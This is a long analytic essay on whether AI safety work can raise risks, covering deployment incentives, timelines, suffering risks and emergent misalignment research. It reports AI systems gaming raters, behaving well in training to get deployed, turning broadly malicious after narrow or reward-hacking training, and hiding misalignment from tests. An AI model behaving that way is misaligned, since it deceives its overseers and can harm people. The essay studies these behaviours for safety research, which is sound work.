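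Guest and colleagues point out that the same problem arises for regulators and anyone else who can influence a release, and that it can arise earlier, when a company decides whether to start or continue training. Their remedies aim to bring the developer's threshold closer to society's. A government that licenses deployment usually gains less from a release than the developer does, so it has less reason to accept the risk. Under a *Windfall Clause*, developers would give away profits above a very high level. In the example, a clause that cut the developer's gain from 10 to 4 would lower its threshold to 4 percent, so it would not release the system with a 5 percent risk.

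### False security

The developer in the valley knows the risk and accepts it, but companies may also deploy a system because they think it is safer than it is. In the example, if a method left the risk at 20 percent but made it look like 5 percent, the developer would release the system and society's expected result would be −950.

Guest and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A system may learn to look as if it has succeeded. Researchers once used human feedback to train a robot to grasp objects, and it learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that the people rating it thought it had grasped the object. A more capable system might behave well in training so that its developer would deploy it. A method may also work on today's systems and fail on later ones, or fix one danger and leave a similar one in place. Some companies may choose safety work for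 how it looks.

Microsoft could probably have used RLHF to make its Bing chatbot less blatantly misaligned when it released the chatbot in 2023. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because the chatbot's behaviour made many people aware of alignment problems and did little harm. RLHF might have hidden those problems without solving them for more capable systems.

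They recommend that outside auditors assess high-risk systems, that researchers state whether they expect a method to keep working on more capable models, and that developers keep the ability to withdraw a model. A company can withdraw a model that customers reach through its servers, but not one whose weights it has published.

### What deployment assurances rest on

Published safety reports give some idea of how companies justify their decisions. On misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also argues that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, given experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and tests of the models themselves. It adds that safeguards would probably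 prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment did exist.

In October, METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI, published an outside assessment of this case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

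This review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Even so, the review bears on both routes to earlier deployment. If the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, alignment research had not yet done much to make those models safe to deploy, and the assurance will weaken as capabilities grow, whatever happens to alignment. There are signs that it has begun to weaken. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave much more access, also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

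The report also implies that the start of internal use can matter more than the public release date. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from outside customers' use of a misaligned model unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. A developer that delayed a public release while its own staff kept using the model would therefore leave most of the risk of catastrophic harm in place.

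### Legible and illegible problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough to hold back a system until someone solves it, and *illegible* if they are likely to overlook it. He concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for reducing existential risk.

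Suppose three problems remain, and companies will deploy once the two legible ones are solved. Researchers will solve those in four and six years and the third, which is illegible, in eight, so companies will deploy two years too early. If a new team solves the four-year problem in three years, its work has no value, because companies are still waiting for the other legible problem. If the team instead solves the six-year problem in five, its work has negative value, because companies deploy a year sooner, when the illegible problem is still three years from a solution.

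Making the illegible problem legible, by contrast, would delay deployment until year eight. Wei Dai considers that almost as good as solving the problem. He adds that once leaders understand a problem, solving it can go from helpful to harmful if other problems remain obscure, so people who work on it should be ready to move on.

The argument relies on what a commenter called the "halt assumption", that leaders will stop when they can see an unsolved problem. The commenter doubted this. Alignment problems are plainly unsolved, yet development continues, and the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The outline of Anthropic's report also counts against a strong version of the assumption, since the company argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and has not waited for that misalignment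 to disappear. If leaders deploy systems with problems they can see, solving those problems makes the deployed systems safer, just as it helps in the valley when the developer is careless.

Wei Dai anticipates a different objection, based on Christiano's defence of RLHF, that solving an obscure problem may require solving a legible one first. He answers that there may be even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. That is true only if people can make progress on them. Several readers asked for examples, and he later published a list of the problems he had tried to make legible over the years.

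Another commenter was less worried about deployment dates than about how people solve legible problems, because their methods often make illegible problems worse. The commenter's main example was RLHF. If raters reward answers that look good, the faults they can see become rarer, while the ones they miss remain or grow. This would be harmful even if no company changed its deployment plans.

Some proposals would write the halt assumption into company policy. Kaplan discusses a suggestion by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies set common limits on capability and promise not to cross each one until they meet a milestone for understanding and monitoring AI. Safety research would then directly determine when more powerful models arrive. This would keep the least careful systems from being built, but if the milestone left out the obscure problems, meeting it would bring forward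 the situation Wei Dai describes.

### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could do harm even without making anything happen sooner. They ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not stop her falling. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall now would break a few bones and a fall from higher up could kill her. The AI version of the argument has four premises:

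1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. **Common decency.** If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

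It follows that we should not provide safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. They don't apply the argument to clean surgical instruments or door locks, since sterilising one scalpel doesn't make the next one more dangerous.

In this argument, the harm is a downstream effect. The measures prevent small failures, as intended, and AI keeps gaining power until a failure occurs that they cannot prevent.

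**Optimists** reject the first premise. They think safety may improve faster than the danger grows, so that no serious failure ever occurs. Cappelen and colleagues reply that reducing the number of disasters isn't enough, because it only postpones the next one and makes it bigger. Safety would have to become nearly perfect, and they doubt that it can for three reasons. Safety always depends on fallible people and devices. It gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, whereas destruction needs no precision. And even if people use AI to improve safety as fast as AI becomes dangerous, the balance between safety and danger will fluctuate, so the danger will get ahead at some point.

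These are reasons to think failure is likely, but the argument needs more than a likely failure. If AI without safety measures is certain to fail with a harm of 10, and AI with them has a 50 percent chance of failing with a harm of 15, the measures reduce the expected harm from 10 to 7.5. They would do net harm only if the later failure were more than twice as bad as the earlier one. If failure is only probable, then, the conclusion depends on whether the measures increase the harm of failure by a larger factor than they reduce its probability. Cappelen and colleagues expect that they would, because they think the potential damage may have no upper limit. They acknowledge that if there is a limit, the argument holds only until a failure would reach it. If the first failure would kill everyone, postponing it does no harm and gives people more time to prevent it.

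**Mitigation** means assuming that failure will come and limiting the damage, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues object that undoing damage is even harder than preventing it and that lost lives cannot be restored. They also argue that mitigation may make the time of failure less predictable, which by itself raises the expected harm if damage grows at an increasing rate the later failure comes. For example, if the harm equals the square of the number of years before failure, a failure in year 3 does a harm of 9. An equal chance of failure in year 1 or year 5 has the same average date but an expected harm of $(1+25)/2=13$. They allow an exception for measures like handles fixed to the rock, which could be a good idea overall because they would help the climber get higher and also let her catch herself.

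The holism objection is that we should not judge everything by the first failure. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack 15 times as deadly, but it is obviously right, because it reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues reply that with AI, the later disasters are not certain. Early disasters might prevent later ones, just as the village's destruction might lead the town to protect itself. They also suggest that AI that seems safe would attract more funding, which would bring the final catastrophe forward.

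That reply makes the argument depend on people learning from small disasters, as Guest and colleagues also suggest about Bing. But Bing did little harm, while a failure as Cappelen and colleagues define it kills at least 10,000 people. Allowing such failures would need strong evidence that governments would respond with effective restrictions rather than a military race or measures against the wrong danger. Cappelen and colleagues stress elsewhere how slowly institutions apply what they learn, which makes an effective response seem less likely.

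The third premise also doesn't hold for every safety measure. It fits a method that makes an unreliable system reliable enough to keep scaling up. But a limit on how powerful systems may become is also a safety measure, and it lowers the power AI is likely to have at its first failure. So the argument counts at most against safety measures that let AI development continue. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence.

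### Whether earlier is worse

Most of these arguments treat an earlier date as harmful, usually because people need time to solve alignment and build institutions that can control powerful AI, and capabilities will keep advancing in the meantime. This concern is now common inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* refers to chief executive Dario Amodei's call for companies to coordinate on a slower pace, and Kaplan writes that uncertainty about alignment means we must avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight.

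Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI development by having AI companies move computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and to safety. The companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and auditors would check the disclosures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year's delay would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the time to set up a more lasting system of control.

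Their estimate gives a sense of how much the 19 days matter. If a year's delay lowered the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, 19 days would lower it by about a twentieth of a point. But the value of a day's delay depends on when it comes. Guest and colleagues mention the view that safety research will be easier later, when researchers know what the riskiest systems look like and can use advanced AI to help. On that view, a day's delay just before AI becomes dangerous is worth far more than one now. A delay is also worth less if careless developers keep working through it while careful ones stop.

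The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), argue that faster technological progress typically lowers the total risk of existential catastrophe, even if it raises the risk in the short run. One reason is that it shortens the time spent at each level of technology. If $\delta(A)$ is the risk per year at technology level $A$ and $v(A)$ is the speed of progress there, the risk accumulated along the way is

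$$H=\int\frac{\delta(A)}{v(A)}\,dA$$

and the chance of surviving it is $e^{-H}$. Doubling the speed at every level halves $H$. For example, ten years in a dangerous period with a risk of 1 percent a year give a total risk of about 9.6 percent, and five years give 4.9. Their other reason is that people become richer. They then value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they are willing to give up more for safety.

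This argument is strong for dangers that persist as long as people live with a technology, such as nuclear war, but weaker for a danger that comes from taking a particular step. If building the first superhuman AI carries a 10 percent risk, the risk is the same whether people build it in 2030 or 2040, unless they use the extra decade to reduce it. And if safety research takes a fixed number of years, arriving sooner makes the step more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy, or enough extra risk from the acceleration itself, would reverse their result. Their model also treats technology as a single quantity, so speeding it up brings forward both protective and dangerous inventions. It therefore doesn't describe a safety project that advances capabilities without advancing safety research.

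Delay still has a downside that safety researchers can overlook. If AI could help prevent pandemics or wars, each year of delay prolongs our exposure to them. Even people who accept the same equation should want powerful AI sooner if they think these other risks are high and the risk from AI is low, and later if they think the opposite.

Some people in the field think that safety researchers should stop worrying about timelines and only ask how to reduce the risk from AI, because the worry can itself do harm. Researchers who fear speeding AI up may refuse jobs at leading companies, which then employ fewer people who care about safety, and may keep ideas secret that others could have built on. They may also take a vague chance of doing harm more seriously than an equally vague chance of doing good. A commenter on Wei Dai's post complained that the fear of advancing capabilities "terrifies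 people out of thinking about AI alignment in novel concrete ways". Another commenter thought that advances in harmful capabilities had been a bigger problem than missed opportunities, but admitted this would be hard to study without bias.

Taken literally, the advice to focus on the risk from AI and ignore its arrival date contradicts itself if an earlier date raises the risk. It makes more sense as a rule of thumb for work that would change the date only slightly. A researcher who expects a real gain in alignment from a method that might bring powerful AI forward by five days has little reason to worry about the five days. It would be a bad rule for a team about to publish an idea that helps large training runs far more than small ones, or to fix the last visible fault keeping a system off the market.

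## Effects on the risk of extreme suffering

An AI that kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips may leave nobody to suffer. One that has learned most but not all of what people care about might instead fill the universe with creatures that can suffer. Alignment work that replaced the first kind of AI with the second would lower the risk of extinction but raise s-risk. Arguments about timing mostly don't account for this, because they treat catastrophe as a single kind of event that better alignment makes less likely.

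This would be a downstream effect of better alignment, so even a perfectly surgical project would have it.

### How partial success could be worse than failure

Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering, calls such outcomes *near misses* in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. In his first example, SignFlip, an AGI contains a perfect representation of human values, $V$, and an instruction to maximise it. An error reverses the sign, so the AGI maximises $-V$ and tries to bring about whatever humans consider worst. Tomasik calls this a toy example and mentions safeguards, such as having independent teams specify the values.

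His other example, MisconfiguredMinds, is a little more realistic. People ask an AGI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but it gets "happy" slightly wrong and creates minds with severe mental illness. These minds would suffer far less intensely than the victims of SignFlip, since the AGI isn't trying to hurt them, but there could be a vast number of them.

People make mistakes of this kind too. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked whether a suspicious email was real. Charles Delavan meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the account. A correct reply or gibberish would have done no harm.

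An AI that holds human values is also vulnerable to threats. It might give up a great deal to prevent humans from being tortured, so a hostile AI would have a reason to threaten torture and perhaps, if refused, to carry it out. The same threat would not work on a paperclip maximiser, which doesn't care about humans. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on s-risks, gives the deliberate creation of suffering in conflicts between AI systems as its main concern.

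Finally, successful alignment leaves people in control, and some people are cruel. If AI lets cruel people rule indefinitely, the bad principal problem becomes an s-risk. The forum essay *What is malevolence?* warns that people with strongly malevolent traits can be hard to recognise and that these traits are compatible with moral convictions, so a ruler might torture people in the belief that they deserve it. Indifference could also lead to extreme suffering. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could make society's moral blind spots permanent.

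### Tomasik's calculation

It seems obvious that an AGI that opposes suffering would be better than one that doesn't. Tomasik uses a rough calculation to question this. Let $d$ be the amount of suffering the future will contain by default, as a fraction of the most that anyone could create, and let $p$ be the probability that a sign error makes the AGI create that maximum. Assume, generously, that without the error the AGI would prevent all suffering. The expected amounts are then

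$$\text{without the concern: } d,\qquad \text{with it: } (1-p)\cdot 0+p\cdot 1=p$$

Giving the AGI a concern for suffering therefore increases expected suffering whenever $p>d$. Tomasik suggests a value of one in a million for $d$. If the chance of a sign error were one in 100,000, the concern would make expected suffering ten times as great.

The result holds because there is far less suffering than there could be, so it could increase much more than it could decrease. Someone who wants to maximise happiness has less to fear from a sign error in their AGI's goal, because an AGI that minimised happiness could remove only the small amount that would otherwise have existed.

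Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no firm view on whether its conclusion is true. Nobody has measured either number. The relevant $p$ is much smaller than the chance that a programmer makes a sign error, because the error would have to survive testing and remain in a system too powerful for anyone to correct.

### Keeping the worst outcomes out of reach

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a 2017 article on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes a way to deal with such errors. He calls a risk *hyperexistential* if the outcome would be worse than an AGI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. *Hyperexistential separation* means designing an AGI so that no small error leads to such an outcome. An AGI with an explicit copy of $V$ violates this principle, because a single sign error could make it maximise $-V$.

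Yudkowsky thinks designers can keep an AGI well away from creating something worse than extinction, because only an AGI that picks out a narrow set of very bad outcomes would do so. He doesn't think they can get equally far from ordinary existential risk, because any system powerful enough to save the world would probably destroy it if someone removed its internal limits.

One apparent solution is a decoy, although Yudkowsky thinks the version described here would fail. The designers give the AGI the goal $U=V+W$, where $W$ treats some harmless event, such as someone writing a specific string on paper, as the worst possible outcome. An AGI with its sign reversed would then cover the universe with paper bearing the string, and anyone who wanted to threaten a correctly working AGI would threaten to write the string. His objection is that the AGI would notice that nobody would write the string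 if it weren't for $W$, and so would leave $W$ out of any successor it built.

His deeper solution is to avoid giving an early AGI a full description of human values, especially of what people consider worse than death. The AGI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any large side effect that its operators had not approved. If it learned from labelled examples, people could give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad".

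However, such a system would have no reason to prefer a painless death to torture if it could not avoid both. The principle also counts against teaching an early AGI everything humans value, which some alignment researchers hope to do. "Alignment" is therefore ambiguous with respect to s-risk, much as total cholesterol is with respect to heart disease. The term covers both making a system reliable at limited tasks and teaching it all human values, which could change s-risk in opposite directions.

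### A sign error at OpenAI

Something like SignFlip has happened, on a very small scale. In 2019, OpenAI was using an early form of RLHF to train GPT-2, a language model, to continue a piece of text in a style that people liked. As Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, explain, the method rewarded text that people would rate highly but included a penalty for straying too far from the original model, which kept the text natural. The reward for a piece of text was

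$$R=r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

where $r$ is the predicted human rating, $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the probabilities that the new and original models give the text, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal model under this reward produces each text with a probability proportional to $\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$.

According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals apparently cancelled for the penalty and left only the rating reversed:

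$$-\left(r+\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}\right)=-r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

The ideal model now produces text with probability proportional to $\rho\,e^{-r/\beta}$, so its writing is fluent but skewed towards whatever people like least. If two equally natural continuations have ratings that differ by 4, and $\beta=1$, the reversal changes the odds from about 55 to 1 in favour of the better one to about 55 to 1 in favour of the worse one.

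OpenAI had told its raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, but the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training finished. They suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any rater halt training, could have prevented this.

The bug is good evidence that a sign error can leave a system's abilities intact, and that an ordinary programming mistake can cause one without a cosmic ray. It also fits Yudkowsky's argument, because the raters' instructions had singled out one kind of text as especially bad and the error made the model produce that kind of text. But this was a single incident in a research model, and the fault was too obvious for anyone to miss before release. It therefore provides almost no evidence about how often a sign error would go undetected in an AGI, the probability that Tomasik's calculation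 needs.

### The exchange between St. Jules and Byrnes

How much weight these mechanisms deserve depends partly on what AI would be like without safety research. This became the main issue in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion that Michael St. Jules (2021) started by asking why any given safety project should lower s-risks more than it raises them. He observed that safety work usually reduces extinction risk as well as some s-risks. Some futures in which AI wipes out humanity contain little suffering, so preventing them could increase suffering on balance.

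Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who declared this as a conflict of interest, replied with three kinds of AI:

- **A** tries to do what a human wants it to do.
- **B** tries to do something weirdly and vaguely related to what a human wants.
- **C** tries to do something totally random.

He granted that C might be better than B for s-risk. But everyone who builds AI wants it to do what they intend, whether or not they worry about catastrophe, and he thought the obvious techniques would get them from C to B but not from B to A. If so, safety research only affects the move from B to A, which he expected to reduce both extinction risk and s-risk. He warned that this argument assumed the kind of AGI he considered most likely, and that other designs might end up with random goals even after reasonable effort.

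St. Jules disagreed with both steps. He saw a continuum from C to A, on which B could be almost anywhere, and asked why safety work would increase s-risk near C but not near A. An AI that shared more of our values might be more interested in creating sentient beings, some of whom could suffer, and might face a greater risk of conflict with other agents.

Byrnes answered with a dartboard analogy. The bullseye is a future of peace and prosperity. Some areas around it are terrible, because an AI that aims at something close to what we want will deal with minds that can suffer. A dart that misses the board, like an AI that only wants paperclips, scores zero. Poor players might therefore do harm by improving just enough to hit the board. But Byrnes expected developers to hit the board anyway, in which case better aim brings them closer to the bullseye. St. Jules was not convinced that this would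 reduce s-risk, even if every dart hit the board.

Byrnes later accepted that an AGI with the full range of human values would have two sources of s-risk that other kinds would lack, sign errors and threats from other AGIs. He thought sign errors were less of a problem than they sounded, and argued that safety research includes working out whether anyone should build such an AGI. St. Jules replied that this research is hard to separate in practice from building one, since today's research on learning human values may help someone build one later, whatever safety researchers conclude.

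Byrnes eventually divided safety research into work that is good under some plausible values and harmful under none, and work that is good under some and harmful under others. He put most technical work in the first group and argued that a clear benefit should outweigh a vague possibility of harm. St. Jules thought the potential harms were specific enough to count, and that reasonable people could disagree about most of the trade-offs.

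### The shape of the curve

The dispute is easier to see as a curve. Let $x$ be how well an AI's goals match what humans want, from 0 for random goals to 1 for a perfect match, and let $S(x)$ be the s-risk at that level. If developers would reach $x_0$ without any safety research, research that adds a small amount $\Delta x$ changes s-risk by about

$$\Delta S\approx S'(x_0)\,\Delta x$$

Tomasik draws a curve of this kind for near misses alone. It starts near zero, because an AI with random goals isn't aiming anywhere near human values, then rises to a peak and returns to zero when alignment is perfect. Byrnes's argument requires $x_0$ to lie beyond the peak and total s-risk, not just the part from near misses, to fall from $x_0$ to $x=1$. St. Jules's question stands as long as nobody has good grounds for thinking that the curve falls, so he doesn't have to show that it rises.

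Other sources of s-risk change how the total risk varies with alignment. An indifferent AI might simulate suffering minds because the simulations are useful to it. Tomasik points out that it would have no inhibition against doing so, while a near-miss AI might at least avoid the worst kinds of agony. The risk from such simulations falls as alignment improves, but the risks from threats and from cruel people in power rise. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the total depends on the risks that rise.

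| Source of s-risk | Random goals | Loosely related goals | Close match | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Suffering as a by-product of other goals | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Threats and cruel rulers, low estimate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Threats and cruel rulers, high estimate | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total with the low estimate** | 3 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| **Total with the high estimate** | 3 | 10 | 11 | 11 |

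Suppose developers would build an AI with loosely related goals by themselves. Byrnes is then right under the low estimate and wrong under the high one, even though the near-miss curve is the same in both. Random goals have the lowest s-risk under both estimates, but that doesn't matter if nobody is going to build an AI with random goals.

Sign errors could also add a second peak to the curve, just short of a perfect match. MisconfiguredMinds belongs in the middle of the scale, but SignFlip requires an almost perfect representation of human values, and Tomasik notes that it gets worse as the representation becomes more precise. Byrnes could answer that the closer an AI gets to doing what people want, the fewer such errors its developers must have made. That is plausible, but it is a claim about engineering practice that the dartboard doesn't establish.

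### Narrow training that makes models malicious

When this exchange took place, there was little evidence about how a nearly aligned system might fail. There is more now, though it comes from language models far less powerful than the AGI under discussion. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but when asked harmless questions unrelated to code, it also began to give violent or illegal advice, praise Nazi ideology and say that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original model. For the later GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent.

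Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. It didn't appear when they trained a model on secure code, or when users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. They infer that the intention behind the assistant's answers matters as well as their content. In causal inference terms, the training was a fat-handed intervention on coding style.

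The frequency of the effect depends on the questions and the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20 percent of the time with eight selected questions, but only 6 percent of the time with 48 preregistered ones. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports the effect in GPT-4o, but consistently in only two of 12 open models, both above 200 billion parameters. Models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early often prevented the misalignment. Betley and colleagues were more doubtful about early stopping, based on results from a smaller model.

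Two findings are directly relevant to the curve. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a model that had never had any alignment training. The persona study, which used one model with 14 billion parameters, traced the behaviour to a pattern of internal activity already present before the harmful training. Blocking this pattern during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to the model without the harmful training raised them to as much as 45.4 percent.

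Language models therefore don't start from random goals. They are trained on human writing, which includes a great deal of malice, and they can imitate that malice before anyone tries to align them. This supports Byrnes's claim that C is not the realistic alternative to safety research. It also makes hyperexistential separation much harder, because the models already have information about what people dread. A small amount of training on a narrow task can also turn a mostly well-behaved model into one that sometimes expresses a wish to harm people, which counts against a smooth curve.

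For s-risk, the kind of misalignment matters as much as the amount. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* says that it would be better for misaligned AI to be indifferent than malicious, and describes sadism and spite as especially concerning. Most benchmarks don't separate these kinds of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that a single misalignment rate hides such differences. It cites earlier work in which training on insecure code made models more inclined to seek control, while training on incorrect advice made them recommend harmful things. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour they saw as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model that occasionally praises cruelty is very different from one that plans to create suffering and has the means to do it.

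Surprisingly mild training can trigger malicious tendencies. One project on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page trained GPT-4.1 only to express unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture, after which 15.9 percent of its answers were misaligned. Another trained models to exploit flaws in how their work was scored on harmless tasks such as writing poems, and GPT-4.1 then produced fantasies about dictatorship. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a case in which this kind of cheating led to broad misalignment in production training. Companies can therefore create malicious tendencies through ordinary capabilities work, even when they aren't trying to align a model.

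*Inoculation prompting* is a partial remedy that adds an instruction to the training data asking for the bad behaviour. The model is then less likely to learn that behaviour as a general trait, and shows much less of it when the instruction is absent. But *Knowingly Wrong* also cites research in which the misalignment disappeared from general tests and returned when a prompt resembled the training data. A method like this could therefore reduce measured s-risk more than actual s-risk.

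### Gloor on standard and targeted work

Lukas Gloor, who used to work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks alignment research raises some s-risks and lowers others, and that its net effect is hard to determine. Progress could raise s-risks by turning distant failures into near misses. But the effect depends on the approach, since using AI for a limited task carries very different risks from teaching it human values. It also depends on what would happen without the research. If safety-minded researchers stopped work, AI companies would still try to align their systems, so many of the unwanted effects would remain.

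Gloor adds that alignment work probably affects s-risk less, in either direction, than the best targeted work does, because its effect is indirect and uncertain in sign. The first reason is better than the second, because uncertainty about the sign lowers a project's expected effect but not the size of its actual effect. For example, a project that is equally likely to add or remove 100 units of suffering has an expected effect of zero, but its actual effect will be large.

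For targeted work, Gloor suggests designing AI systems with hyperexistential separation and preventing them from developing malevolent motives. The Center on Long-Term Risk also studies *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they began with. These might make conflicts between AI systems less catastrophic, but AI systems might not adopt them. Targeted work can have side effects too. Researchers who study malicious models have to create some of these models, and anyone can access the methods they publish.

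Some targeted work seems to avoid the trade-off. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A case for model persona research* argues that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risk and s-risk. If that is right, people can support this work without agreeing on which risk matters more.

### How much suffering counts

Standard alignment work has no such guarantee, so its value depends on how bad astronomical suffering is compared with extinction. Let $w$ be that ratio. If a research programme lowers the probability of extinction by $\Delta e$ and raises the probability of astronomical suffering by $\Delta s$, it does good on balance when

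$$\Delta e>w\,\Delta s$$

If a piece of safety work lowers the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points and raises the risk of astronomical suffering (s-risk) by 0.01 points, it does more good than harm in the view of anyone who thinks astronomical suffering is less than 200 times as bad as extinction.

How much the argument between St. Jules and Byrnes matters to someone depends on their $w$. Suppose the programme is equally likely to raise or lower s-risk by 0.01 points. To someone with $w=10$, that change is worth 0.1 either way, against a gain of 2 from preventing extinction, so its sign hardly matters. To someone with $w=1{,}000$, it is worth 10 either way, so its sign determines whether the programme is good overall. A person who cares only about reducing suffering would not count extinction as a loss in itself, so for them the slope of the curve is almost all that matters.

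Someone could also reach that position without a high value of $w$. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. If so, alignment work might change s-risk by whole percentage points. A programme that lowered extinction risk by 2 points but raised s-risk by 1 would do net harm in the view of anyone who thinks astronomical suffering is more than twice as bad as extinction. Many people with quite ordinary moral views would think that.

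## Estimating net value from several effects

A weight on suffering is enough to compare two risks, but most projects also affect capabilities, timelines and companies' precautions, and take up the time of people who could have done other work. Guest and colleagues advise funders to ask three questions about any alignment project: how much it would reduce the risks of accidents and misuse, how much it would increase them, and whether anything could limit the increases. To combine the first two answers into a single number, funders need a common unit, estimates, and care not to count the same harm twice.

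### From a list of effects to a total

The method has six steps.

1. Fix the alternative. "Not doing the project" is too vague, because the result depends on what the team would do with its time and on what other teams would do.
2. List the outcomes that matter, such as existential catastrophe and astronomical suffering, and choose one unit for all of them.
3. Draw the causal paths from the project to those outcomes.
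4. Choose the variables to add up so that each path counts exactly once.
5. Estimate how much the project would change each variable, compared with the alternative.
6. Multiply each change by the value of one unit of that variable, and add the results.

In symbols, the net value is approximately

$$V\approx\sum_j v_j\,\Delta x_j$$

where $\Delta x_j$ is the change that the project causes in variable $j$, and $v_j$ is the value of one more unit of that variable while the other listed variables stay the same. This is a first-order formula, which means that it treats each $v_j$ as a constant.

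The hypothetical training method shows how it works. The unit is one percentage point of catastrophe risk avoided, and the numbers are invented.

| What the method changes | Effect on catastrophe risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Models follow people's intentions more closely | −0.013 |
| Models become more capable | +0.001 |
| Companies relax other precautions | +0.002 |
| **Total if powerful AI arrives on the same date** | **−0.010** |

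The method also makes training 10 percent more efficient, which brings powerful AI forward by about 19 days, or 0.052 years. Let $c$ be the number of percentage points of catastrophe risk that a year's delay would remove. Then

$$V=0.010-0.052\,c$$

and the project breaks even when $c=0.010/0.052\approx0.19$. This is its *break-even rate*. Anyone who thinks that a year's delay would lower the risk by less than 0.19 points should favour the project, and anyone who thinks it would lower the risk by more should oppose it. They don't have to agree on an exact figure, only on which side of 0.19 it falls.

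At 0.1 points a year, the net value is 0.0048 points, or about one chance in 21,000 of preventing a catastrophe. At one point a year, the net value is −0.042 points, because the harm from the earlier date is about five times the gain.

### What a year's delay is worth

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that the best time to build a superintelligent system depends on how fast people can make such systems safer and on the background risk of extinction. So the value of a year's delay is roughly the fall in deployment risk over that year minus the background extinction risk that year.

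If deployment risk falls by 0.5 points a year and the background risk is 0.1 points a year, waiting a year reduces total risk by 0.4 points, and the training method does harm. If deployment risk falls by only 0.2 points a year, waiting a year reduces total risk by 0.1 points, and the method does good. If safety research has stalled and deployment risk is no longer falling, waiting only exposes people to other dangers, so deploying 19 days sooner is a benefit.

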